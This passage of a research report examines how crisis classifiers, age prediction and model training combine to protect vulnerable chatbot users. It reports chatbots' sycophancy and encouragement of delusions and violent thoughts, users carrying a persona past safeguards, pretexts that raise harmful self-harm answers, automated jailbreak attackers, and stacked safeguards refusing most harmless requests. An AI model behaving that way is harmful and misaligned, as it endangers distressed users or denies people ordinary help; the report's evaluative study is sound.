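OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users with very different levels of protection. Because the final rate can't exceed 100%, ChatGPT passed at most 67% of the tests in long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update, and at most 72% of the tests across conversations. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so these limits do not apply to ordinary use.

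The figures also don't isolate the effect of the notes. OpenAI updated its policies and ChatGPT's training at the same time, and it attributes the gains to all the updates combined. Notes about earlier chats are unlikely to explain an improvement within a single conversation, which more likely came from the training.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note can affect a person's later chats. If a note mistakes a novelist's suicidal character for the novelist, ChatGPT may treat her as suicidal the next time she asks about medication. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about the few people who have an inaccurate note.

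### When the harm is in the agreement

A classifier that reads only the user's messages has difficulty detecting delusions and emotional dependence, because the harm may lie in the chatbot's replies. For example, a user might ask whether a pattern in some numbers could be important, which isn't alarming in itself. But if the chatbot keeps calling the pattern historic for weeks, the user may come to believe it.

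The best evidence on how this happens comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families did. About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

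The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. People who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to write romantic messages, so this does not prove that romance kept people talking. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean across all 4,761 was 82. A small number must therefore have been extremely long, and a classifier with a short input limit would miss the beginning of those.

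Starting a new chat did not always interrupt a spiral either. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. Other participants used rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. A new chat can therefore remove the signs of danger a safeguard needs while the user brings back the harmful persona.

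These findings come from a small group who volunteered because they believed chatbots had harmed them. There was no comparison group, and healthy users may also receive a lot of flattery. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which did poorly on delusions in other tests, though Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5. The study describes what the chatbots did in these cases, but it can't show how often they do the same with the general public.

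The study by Moore and colleagues also includes a small test of how well a classifier handles such conversations. A Gemini model labeled each message after reading it with the three messages before it. Its labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of 560 messages. Corrected for chance, its agreement with people was 0.57, close to the 0.61 between people.

The tool was less reliable on some of the most serious messages. People confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had flagged for suicidal thoughts (85% precision), but only 82 of the 133 it had flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Distinguishing role-play from sincere statements took many rounds of revision. Precision would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, where such messages are rarer. Moore and colleagues warn that their categories cannot separate delusional conversations from others, and they recommend the tool only for broad statistics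 or for choosing messages for people to check.

Giving a classifier both sides of the conversation would address part of the problem, because it could compare the user's growing certainty with the chatbot's growing praise. The main model already has both sides, but this can make its judgment worse, since it tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. A separate classifier did not write those replies, which is a good reason to use one for delusions, though Moore and colleagues did not test whether it would work.

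### Adding up weak signs

Emotional dependence can develop through messages that each look acceptable. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) divides the process into five stages. A person first uses the chatbot as a tool, then attributes thoughts and feelings to it, and then adapts to its apparent social role. Next, the attachment extends into daily life, and finally the chatbot displaces human relationships.

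Their system cannot observe the stage directly, so it estimates the probability of each one and updates the estimates after every message. A simplified example with two groups of users shows why this helps. Suppose 1% of users are dependent, and some sign of attachment appears in 30% of their messages but only 10% of other users' messages. If each message is separate evidence, the odds that a user is dependent after n messages, k of which contain the sign, are:

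odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.30 / 0.10)ᵏ × (0.70 / 0.90)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One message with the sign raises the probability of dependence from 1% to about 3%, which would justify very little action. If 6 of 20 messages contain the sign, the probability is about 18%, and if 12 of 40 do, it is about 83%. The sign appears in 30% of messages in both the 20-message and 40-message records, so the difference comes entirely from the length of the record. One bad evening can produce several similar messages, so messages in a real conversation are not independent evidence, and a real system would have to update more cautiously.

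Besides keeping a record, Picano and Niyato's system estimates before each reply how different response strategies, such as encouraging companionship or maintaining boundaries, would affect the relationship later. It permits a strategy only if at least one possible continuation keeps the estimated risk below a set limit. In simulations where protective replies had little effect, this planning reduced harm and was about as useful to the user as a filter with memory.

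The simulated users followed the researchers' model of dependence, and nobody knows how closely real people follow it. The result gives developers a reason to add memory to a safeguard, but it does not establish the threshold at which they should act.

### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction applies a classifier to accounts instead of messages. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience when the age prediction is uncertain.

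An account classified as belonging to someone under 18 moves into ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces content such as graphic violence, romantic role-play and unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should also avoid encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. An adult misclassified as under 18 keeps the account and can remove the restrictions with a live selfie or an identity document.

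The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would be given the adult version. Sherwood News relayed the same figure, which had caused concern inside OpenAI because the company was planning an adult mode. OpenAI later postponed it.

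TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which adults were given teenage restrictions. No rate has been published for this error. The system has an easier task than a crisis classifier because minors are far more common than people in acute crisis. If about 100 million of 900 million weekly users were minors and the system misclassified 5% of adults, an invented rate, it would flag 88 million minors and 40 million adults. Its precision would be 69%, while the crisis classifier in the earlier example had a precision of 2.5% at the same false-positive rate.

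Children who give a false birth date may be much harder to identify than the 12% figure suggests. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute on accounts registered to adults. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested they were teenagers, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

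The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about how people develop at that age, but the accounts still did not change. The main model had the information, but the system that controlled the protections did not act on it. OpenAI could fix this by letting a clear statement of age in a chat trigger the switch. The test accounts may have differed from a real child's in other ways, such as hours of use, so the result does not give a general error rate.

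The model's stricter behavior with teenagers, the teen settings and the parental alerts can all depend on the user's age category. If the system mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, the child may lose all three safeguards.

Correct classification did not guarantee a better response either. Fowler reports that on teenagers' accounts, when a crisis resource was called for, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before ChatGPT for Teens launched and 23% after. Referrals to a specific kind of professional, such as a doctor or therapist, fell from 68% to 58% of replies, although ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause the decline.

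### Alerts that seemed to need a history

The same tests suggest that a safeguard can depend too much on an account's history. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Some of the conversations lasted an hour. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

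OpenAI disputes the result. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, quotes a spokesperson as saying that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours. Most of the tests may therefore have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert, which the delay would not explain.

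If the alerts do require a long record, they can identify a teenager who has been struggling for weeks but miss one who announces a plan on the first evening. A classifier that reads single messages has the opposite weakness. A developer could cover both cases with two triggers, one for a single severe message and another for weaker signs that accumulate.

### The privacy cost of context

If the same company runs the chatbot and the classifier and keeps no extra copy, letting the classifier read the current conversation exposes little new information. Using earlier conversations is more intrusive because someone has to store them or a record of them. OpenAI's short, temporary notes reveal less than full transcripts would, but they focus on what a person is most likely to want to keep private.

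Common Sense Media criticizes Anthropic for now keeping conversations for five years, up from 30 days, and says most users probably don't know about the change. The editable profile that lets a teenager avoid Claude's protections also lets an adult delete a record of a past breakdown. A developer could make safety notes impossible to edit, but then people couldn't correct inaccurate notes about themselves.

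Checking a user's age requires information that the conversation may not contain. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considers worthwhile. Persona, an outside company, carries out the checks and deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Passing the check also ends age prediction for that account, so adults can stop the continuing analysis of their habits, but only by giving Persona a selfie or an identity document.

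Human review is the most intrusive option. A former member of the OpenAI team that examined disturbing chats told the Pulitzer Center that she used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. Moore and colleagues still suggest exploring a system in which crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation, because many of their participants went through repeated crises and a helpline number may not be enough for everyone. Some people would welcome that help, but others might stop confiding in the chatbot once they knew a stranger could join. Farinhas and colleagues warn that unnecessary escalation can make people less willing to disclose what they are going through, which would leave both the classifier and the model without the context they need.

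## Experiments that put a classifier and a model together

Separate scores for a classifier and a model don't show how many people both would fail. To find out, researchers can run the same scenarios on the same model with and without a classifier and compare the results. Few have done this with scenarios involving people in crisis. MindGuard's developers made the most informative attempt.

### Adding MindGuard to a simulated therapist

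Farinhas and colleagues had one language model play a patient and another play an AI therapist. They wrote 145 scenarios, 67 about suicide or self-harm and 78 about harm to others. Each conversation began with an ordinary worry, such as stress at work. At a set point, the researchers told the simulated patient to bring up a crisis, openly in some scenarios and in veiled terms in others. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 725 conversations for each combination of therapist and classifier.

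A language model judged the results on two measures. It counted a crisis as missed if the therapist carried on with ordinary therapy instead of intervening at once, for example by offering crisis resources. It counted harmful engagement if the therapist normalized, encouraged or helped with something dangerous, whether or not it had noticed the crisis. The table shows the results with GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, as the therapist.

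| Added to GLM-4.6 | Missed crises | Harmful engagement |
|---|---:|---:|
| No classifier | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Best general-purpose classifier | about 14% | about 7% |
| MindGuard 4B | 7.6% | 3.3% |

With MindGuard, missed crises fell from about 182 to about 55 of the 725 conversations. Farinhas and colleagues report the same pattern for two versions of Qwen3, another open-weight model.

### The flag worked through the model

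When the classifier flagged a risk in this experiment, the therapist model received an instruction to deal with it and wrote its next reply with that instruction in its context. The flag did not show a banner or block a reply. The classifier detected the risk, but the response still depended on what the model had learned to do for someone in danger. A model that follows instructions poorly would gain less from the same flags.

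The remaining 7.6% may therefore include both crises the classifier missed and crises it flagged but the model didn't act on. MindGuard 4B's default verdicts missed 6 of the 42 risky messages (14%) in the psychologists' test. If it also missed 14% of the simulated crises, whether or not the model would have caught them alone, and the model acted on every flag, about 3.6% of crises would get past both. The measured rate is about twice that. The gap could exist because the classifier and the model tend to miss the same crises, because the model fails to follow some instructions, or because the simulated messages are harder to classify than those in the psychologists' test. The published results don't separate these explanations.

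A banner could have reduced missed crises no matter how badly the model followed instructions, but it would not have reduced harmful engagement, because it doesn't change the model's reply.

The combined figure may also overstate how well the classifier protects suicidal users. In the psychologists' test, MindGuard 4B missed six of the 20 messages about self-harm but caught all 22 about harm to others. More than half the simulated scenarios were about harm to others.

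### Reasons to discount the improvement

GLM-4.6 wrote and labeled the patients' messages in MindGuard's training data. It later judged every conversation in the experiment, including those in which it had played the therapist. MindGuard was therefore trained and tested on the same model's judgments of what counts as a crisis. This casts more doubt on MindGuard's lead over other classifiers than on the finding that some classifier is better than none.

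The researchers took a majority vote over five judgments of each conversation, which removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. Lyu and colleagues tested a different model as a judge. It gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs, but it marked most of the replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one.

A bigger omission is harmless conversations. Every scenario contained a crisis, so the experiment did not count unnecessary interventions in harmless conversations, and a classifier that flagged every message would have done very well. This may have favored MindGuard in the table. On the psychologists' messages, MindGuard 4B's default verdicts raised 40 false alarms, against 17 for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. If the simulation used the same default verdicts, part of MindGuard's advantage came from flagging more readily, which the scoring did not penalize.

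Simulated patients also follow a script. MindGuard's training conversations and many of the test conversations had the same structure, with several safe messages followed by a scripted turn toward danger. Real people may mention a dangerous plan in their first message, or take it back and return to it an hour later. Sword Health built the classifier, designed the scenarios and ran the comparison, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it has released the models and the psychologists' labels for others to test. Farinhas and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative demonstration.

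The benefit also depends on how many crises the model misses alone. MindGuard cut GLM-4.6's missed crises by 70%, which meant 17.5 fewer misses in every 100. For a model that missed only 2%, the same 70% cut would mean 1.4 fewer misses in every 100, with just as many false alarms in harmless conversations. A better-trained model may also miss different cases, so the classifier might not cut its misses by 70%.

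### An experiment that counted wrong interventions

One experiment on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, did measure the drawbacks of supervision. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a language model instructed to supervise another chatbot's conversations. It looks for unhealthy emotional dynamics, such as subtle manipulation, which a crisis classifier would usually miss.

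Across five chatbots, SHIELD cut inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% and left 95% of appropriate interactions intact. Its interventions were correct 63.3% of the time, and the rest interfered with something acceptable. As with crisis classifiers, that precision would fall if inappropriate replies were rarer than in the test.

A lonely person may feel a needless interruption from an AI companion as a rejection, so a developer would have to weigh those interruptions against the harm prevented. The SHIELD results include figures for both, but the MindGuard experiment does not report both.

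### Seven safeguards around one model

The broadest measurements of how safeguards fail together come from research on a different problem, jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They included an 8B guard model (a classifier that checks both requests and replies), two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, and a cautious system prompt. An automated attacker then searched for wordings that would get harmful answers to 100 requests.

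The study's most useful feature is a control that earlier work lacked, in which Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same search on the model with no safeguard. The repeated runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Any two safeguards would therefore appear to fail together, even if they shared no weakness, because the attacker finds some requests easier than others.

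Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were more correlated than the control, which was two runs with no safeguard, but by at most 0.026, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The study therefore found no pair distinguishably more correlated than the control. The safeguards were still far from independent, and a developer who multiplied their failure rates would have been badly wrong about how often they failed together.

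Much of the shared failure came from the difficulty of the cases. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation among those 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an equally small model with stronger safety training, difficulty explained only 34% of the correlation. The share evidently varies between models, so a developer can't apply a figure from one chatbot to another.

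The tests on Llama-2 also showed that a high detection rate can be misleading. One probe blocked 514 of 800 harmful prompts but prevented very few harmful answers, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway. A crisis classifier with excellent recall could likewise add little more than a banner if the chatbot already recognizes that the flagged users are suicidal.

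### What the extra layers bought

The guard model accounted for almost all of the reduction in harmful answers on Vicuna. The attacker got a harmful answer to 74% of requests without safeguards and 3% with the guard model alone. Adding the other six safeguards lowered that to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Those six safeguards also made the system refuse many more harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the bare model refused 8, the model with the guard refused 26, and the full system refused 83. In 23 cases the full system refused a request that no safeguard had refused when tested alone, because some safeguards changed the input or the model's behavior in ways that affected the others.

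Testing the safeguards separately also overestimated their combined protection. When the researchers removed the guard model and combined the other six safeguards, the attacker succeeded on 57% of requests, not the 47% predicted from the separate results. A developer who adds a crisis classifier, a cautious system prompt and an instruction triggered by flags should therefore test them together, on both harmless and dangerous conversations.

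Thresholds didn't carry over from one kind of text to another either. One probe, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test. A crisis classifier with a threshold set on everyday chatbot traffic might likewise raise far more false alarms when people discuss grief or depression.

### The same guard under different pressure

The guard model's 3% applied to only one attacker. A second automated attacker, which worked differently, got past the guard on 19% of requests. It tried a median of 24 wordings per request, compared with 720 for the first.

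With no safeguard, the second attacker succeeded on 22% of requests, so the guard lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points. These results show that a classifier can look nearly perfect against one kind of attack and add little protection against another. They don't show how the guard would have handled identical prompts, because the attacker adapted its wording to each configuration. The study recommends that anyone who reports how safeguards fail together also name the attacker and the model.

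### A hostile user and a distressed one

These numbers may not apply to people in distress, because the study covers only single messages sent to two small, old models by an attacker who wanted forbidden information. Alotaibi and Ahmed say it does not establish the same pattern for multi-turn conversations or the most capable models.

A hostile user keeps rewording a request until it gets past the safeguard. Someone in distress may also disguise what they mean, but usually for other reasons. A teenager may joke about not needing to study for next year's exams to see whether anyone notices. An adult may say a question is for a friend because he is ashamed or fears that the chatbot will alert someone. Most of these people know nothing about how the safeguards work, and many will try only once, so a failure rate measured after hundreds of attempts is little help in predicting how often the safeguards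 will fail them.

With vulnerable users, the failures of a classifier and a chatbot could overlap more or less than they did in the jailbreak study. An attacker searches for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once, which a joking teenager does not do. But an indirect remark can be hard for both systems to interpret even when nobody is trying to fool them. The older theory of shared software failures assumes that the mix of inputs doesn't change in response to the safeguards, so it may fit distressed users better than attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this assumption fails when an opponent chooses the inputs.

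The standard for success also differs between hostile and suicidal users. Blocking a hostile user is enough if the information stays hidden. A chatbot that blocks a suicidal person and offers nothing else withholds a dangerous detail, but it may also end the only conversation in which that person was willing to talk. Farinhas and colleagues warn that disengagement can itself be a safety failure in mental health support. A suicidal person who is determined to learn about a method may also press as hard as any attacker, and that person needs both refusal and support.

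A model can detect risk in disguised language that a classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user of Ash, the mental health chatbot mentioned earlier, who had explained a private code for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier did not flag the messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. A single case can't show how often this happens.

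### What a pretext does to the model's answers

A pretext is a harmless-sounding reason for a dangerous request. Stamatis and colleagues measured the effect of pretexts with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. They sent each prompt first without a pretext and then with a short one that made it sound like ordinary work. Each version went 100 times to Ash's underlying model and six general-purpose models. A language model judged whether each answer could enable the behavior or presented it as normal or positive.

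| Share of harmful answers | Self-harm, no pretext | Self-harm, with pretext | Eating disorders, no pretext | Eating disorders, with pretext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 35.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
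| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 38.1% | 90.7% |

The pretext barely changed GPT-5's rate of harmful answers about self-harm but more than quadrupled Kimi K2's. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the pretext, so a model's score on plain requests doesn't predict how it will respond to disguised ones. Ash lost much of its advantage on self-harm, and its rate was no longer distinguishable from Gemini 3 Flash's. For eating disorders, the pretext raised the rate of harmful answers in every model except GPT-5.2.

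The percentages are less precise than they look because each comes from only ten different prompts. A model that failed every time on one prompt and never on the others would score 10%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

All these results describe trained-in judgment alone. Stamatis and colleagues turned off Ash's classifier and banner and tested the other models without system prompts. A natural next experiment would be to add a classifier to this test, because a classifier has no task to help with and a plausible reason may be less likely to change its output. If a request still names self-harm, a broad classifier might flag it despite the pretext, but it would then also flag the same request from a teacher who really is preparing a lesson.

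### An older multi-turn test near its ceiling

Stamatis and colleagues also repeated a test that Schoene and Canca published in 2025. A scripted user asks about self-harm or suicide over nine or eleven messages and keeps giving new reasons for wanting to know. Ash and the four OpenAI models reported in detail gave safe replies at least 98.9% of the time. Even the older GPT-4o scored above 99%. Because almost every model gets nearly full marks, developers can no longer use this test to tell which one is safer.

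These scores also count replies rather than conversations. GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies in 100 runs of the suicide scenario, so up to 12% of the conversations may have contained one. The test also defines failure more narrowly than the pretext experiment. A reply fails only if it gives enough information to answer the user's original question about how to hurt or kill themselves, so a reply that merely makes self-harm seem normal can pass.

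*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested companion chatbots with simulated users who react to the chatbot's replies, unlike scripted tests, where the user's messages are fixed in advance. The simulated users press the chatbot toward a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. Across ten models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. With seven exchanges and no external classifier, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. Choosing a better-trained model can therefore matter at least as much as adding a classifier to a weak one.

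Liao and colleagues trained a classifier on the failures they found. At recognizing unsafe companion replies, it scored 68 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 37 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. These scores do not show how many of the unsafe conversations would have gone better with the classifier attached, because that also depends on what the system does after a flag.

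## An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The combined experiments relied mostly on simulated users and automated attackers. Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the mental health chatbot that did well on most of their benchmark prompts. Ash's trained model and a separate classifier both ran during these conversations, so the audit can show how often one safeguard caught a risk the other missed.

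### How Ash works

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Slingshot AI developed Ash. The company further trained a general-purpose language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymized mental health transcripts from several schools of therapy, then adjusted it using clinicians' annotations and human feedback on its answers. Slingshot treats this trained model as the main safeguard. When a user seems to be at risk, the model is supposed to point them to 988, the American crisis line, or a local equivalent.

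The classifier runs in parallel with the main model and has two stages. The first converts the user's text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned this stage for high recall. The second, a slower language model, checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. The classifier has no access to the main model's internal state or replies.

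If the second stage confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, during which the system monitors its replies more closely. A flag may therefore also affect what Ash writes.

### What the audit counted

Stamatis and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model assessed each session four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with summaries and excerpts from the user's earlier sessions as background.

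When the judge flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, a session went to review if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers raised the threshold to three.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
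| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash's model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Missed by both | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three joint misses involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline, though it recommended 988 two sessions later.

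In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources. The user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. In feedback, the user wrote that the urge to cut had gone away after the conversation. A clinician might consider that a good outcome, but the researchers counted the conversation as a failure.

### Three of 80, not three of 800

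Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, repeats the figure in *Chatbot Safety* and calls the results reassuring.

The 800 sessions are a poor denominator for the failure rate, which the study's methods section defines as a share of sessions in which clinicians confirmed a risk. Clinicians found no current risk in 264 of the 800. In another 456, the classifier had already fired, so a joint miss was impossible.

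A more informative figure is that Ash's model missed 3 of the 80 risk cases that the classifier had missed, or 3.75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The classifier had not fired in these sessions, so neither the banner nor the risk mitigation mode could have helped. The figure therefore measures how well the model did without the classifier, with real people whose messages the classifier had failed to recognize as risky.

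The share of all at-risk sessions that both safeguards missed is harder to establish, because clinicians did not review the 456 sessions the classifier caught. If all 456 involved a real risk, the judge found 536 at-risk sessions, and both safeguards missed 0.56% of them. If none did, both safeguards missed 3.75% of the at-risk sessions.

The same gap leaves the classifier's recall unknown. The classifier missed at least 80 of the 536 sessions the judge flagged as at-risk, or 15%, and a larger share if some of the 456 it caught were false alarms. Areias, Botelho and colleagues note in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) that the study of Ash did not report the classifier's own performance. The study also doesn't give the number of sessions in which the classifier fired but the judge saw no risk, so nobody outside the company can calculate a false-positive rate.

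### Why the correlation is unknown

The formula for joint misses requires each safeguard's miss rate over the same at-risk sessions, but the audit supplies only half of the counts needed.

| At-risk sessions | Model gave crisis resources | Model did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier caught | Not reported | Not reported | At most 456 |
| Classifier missed | 77 | 3 | 80 |

The published counts are compatible with a positive, zero or negative correlation between the two safeguards' misses. Suppose all 456 sessions in the top row involved a real risk. The correlation would be about 0.18 if the model gave crisis resources in every one, zero if it failed to in 17 of them (the same 3.75% as in the bottom row), and about −0.08 if it failed to in 46. A negative correlation would mean that each safeguard tended to catch what the other missed.

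Stamatis and colleagues explain that when a user mentions past or less urgent suicidal thoughts, Ash may continue an ordinary therapeutic conversation while the classifier shows the banner. Each of those replies would count as a miss by the model, even if a psychologist would approve of it. A small positive correlation may therefore not be the best guess, even though a message plain enough for the classifier should also be easy for the model.

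Filling in the empty cells would also show what the classifier contributes. The model gave crisis resources in 77 at-risk sessions that the classifier missed. The number of sessions in which only the classifier provided them is unknown, but at the 3.75% rate it would be about 17 in 20,000. Slingshot could count these sessions from its records, but risk mitigation mode may have changed Ash's replies once the classifier fired. A cleaner test would replay each conversation up to the flagged message and let the model answer with the classifier switched off.

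### The check on 600 random sessions

If the judge and the classifier both missed a risk, the session never reached a clinician. To look for such cases, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 sessions, drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found a real risk in six, and Ash's model had given crisis resources in each. At December's threshold, the judge flagged all six, along with five harmless sessions.

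A system with a low failure rate can still show no failures in 600 sessions. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly three divided by the number of observations. Stamatis and colleagues therefore put the upper limit for joint misses at 0.5% of all conversations.

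That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 1% of the conversations involved a risk. A rate of 0.5% across 20,000 sessions is 100 sessions, or half of the roughly 200 at-risk sessions implied by the sample. The evidence about people at risk consists of six cases, all handled successfully. A system that failed in 40% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of handling six in a row successfully.

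The study also estimates between 3 and 5.5 joint misses across all 20,000 conversations. The higher number comes from dividing the three known misses by 54.1%, the lowest plausible value for the judge's recall. This assumes that the sessions the judge overlooked were no harder for Ash than the ones it flagged. But the judge and Ash are both language models and may well miss the same faint hints, so the real number could be higher than 5.5.

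The random sample also suggests that many of the classifier's 456 catches were false alarms. If all of them had been real, the sample of 600 should have contained about 16 at-risk sessions instead of six. If there were 200 at-risk sessions in total, the classifier missed 40% of them, and 1.5% got past both safeguards. These estimates are rough because they rest on only six cases, but they put the classifier's recall well below the 85% it would have if every catch were real.

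### The user with a private code

The model understood one user's private code, but the classifier missed it. The user had told Ash that certain shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a scar. Colors gave the level of risk, with black for "intensely thinking of it" and red for "about to do it". Later the user wrote only in shapes and colors, so those messages didn't explicitly mention suicide or self-harm.

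The user had invented the code, so more training data would not have solved this problem. The classifier's second stage, a language model, might have been able to use the user's earlier explanation, but it checks only what the first stage passes on. The embedding of a red shape is unlikely to resemble those of the first stage's examples of suicidal messages.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation, as MindGuard does, might avoid this failure. A developer could also have the second stage read a random sample of unflagged sessions in full, which would at least show how often the first stage misses something.

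### Whom and what the audit leaves out

Slingshot employs four of the study's researchers, and Hull and colleagues report that a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli, has received a research grant from the company. The transcripts are private for good reason, so outsiders can't repeat the clinicians' reviews. In the study's favor, the researchers counted all three awkward cases as failures and published the judge's full instructions.

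Under those instructions, if a user explicitly denies any intent to act, the judge should treat the denial as a strong protective factor and, in most cases, not flag the session. Yet Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. The audit may therefore leave out some of the people a clinician would worry about most.

Users who opted into research may also differ from those who didn't. Someone afraid of being reported might refuse to share data and also hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, which would make the missing conversations harder than the ones in the sample.

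The audit covers only suicide and self-harm, not delusions, eating disorders or threats to other people, and good results on suicide do not carry over to these. In the chat logs of people who reported harm from chatbots, Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots encouraged self-harm in a small number of cases but encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases in which users disclosed them. Because these users were selected for harm, the rates are weak evidence about Ash, but the difference between the two risks is still a reason to audit each one separately.

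Finally, the audit counts a session as a success if Ash gave crisis resources at any point. A session passes even if Ash gave only a curt reply with a phone number, or missed hints for twenty minutes first. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether hotline text appears can be misleading.

Areias and colleagues used a stricter standard in a simulation for Sword Health, the company behind MindGuard. Psychologists rated whether each reply to a person at risk was proportionate, asked suitable questions, offered the right resources and followed up. By their ratings, GPT-5-chat on its own had an estimated 63% chance of responding properly, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B had a 28% chance.

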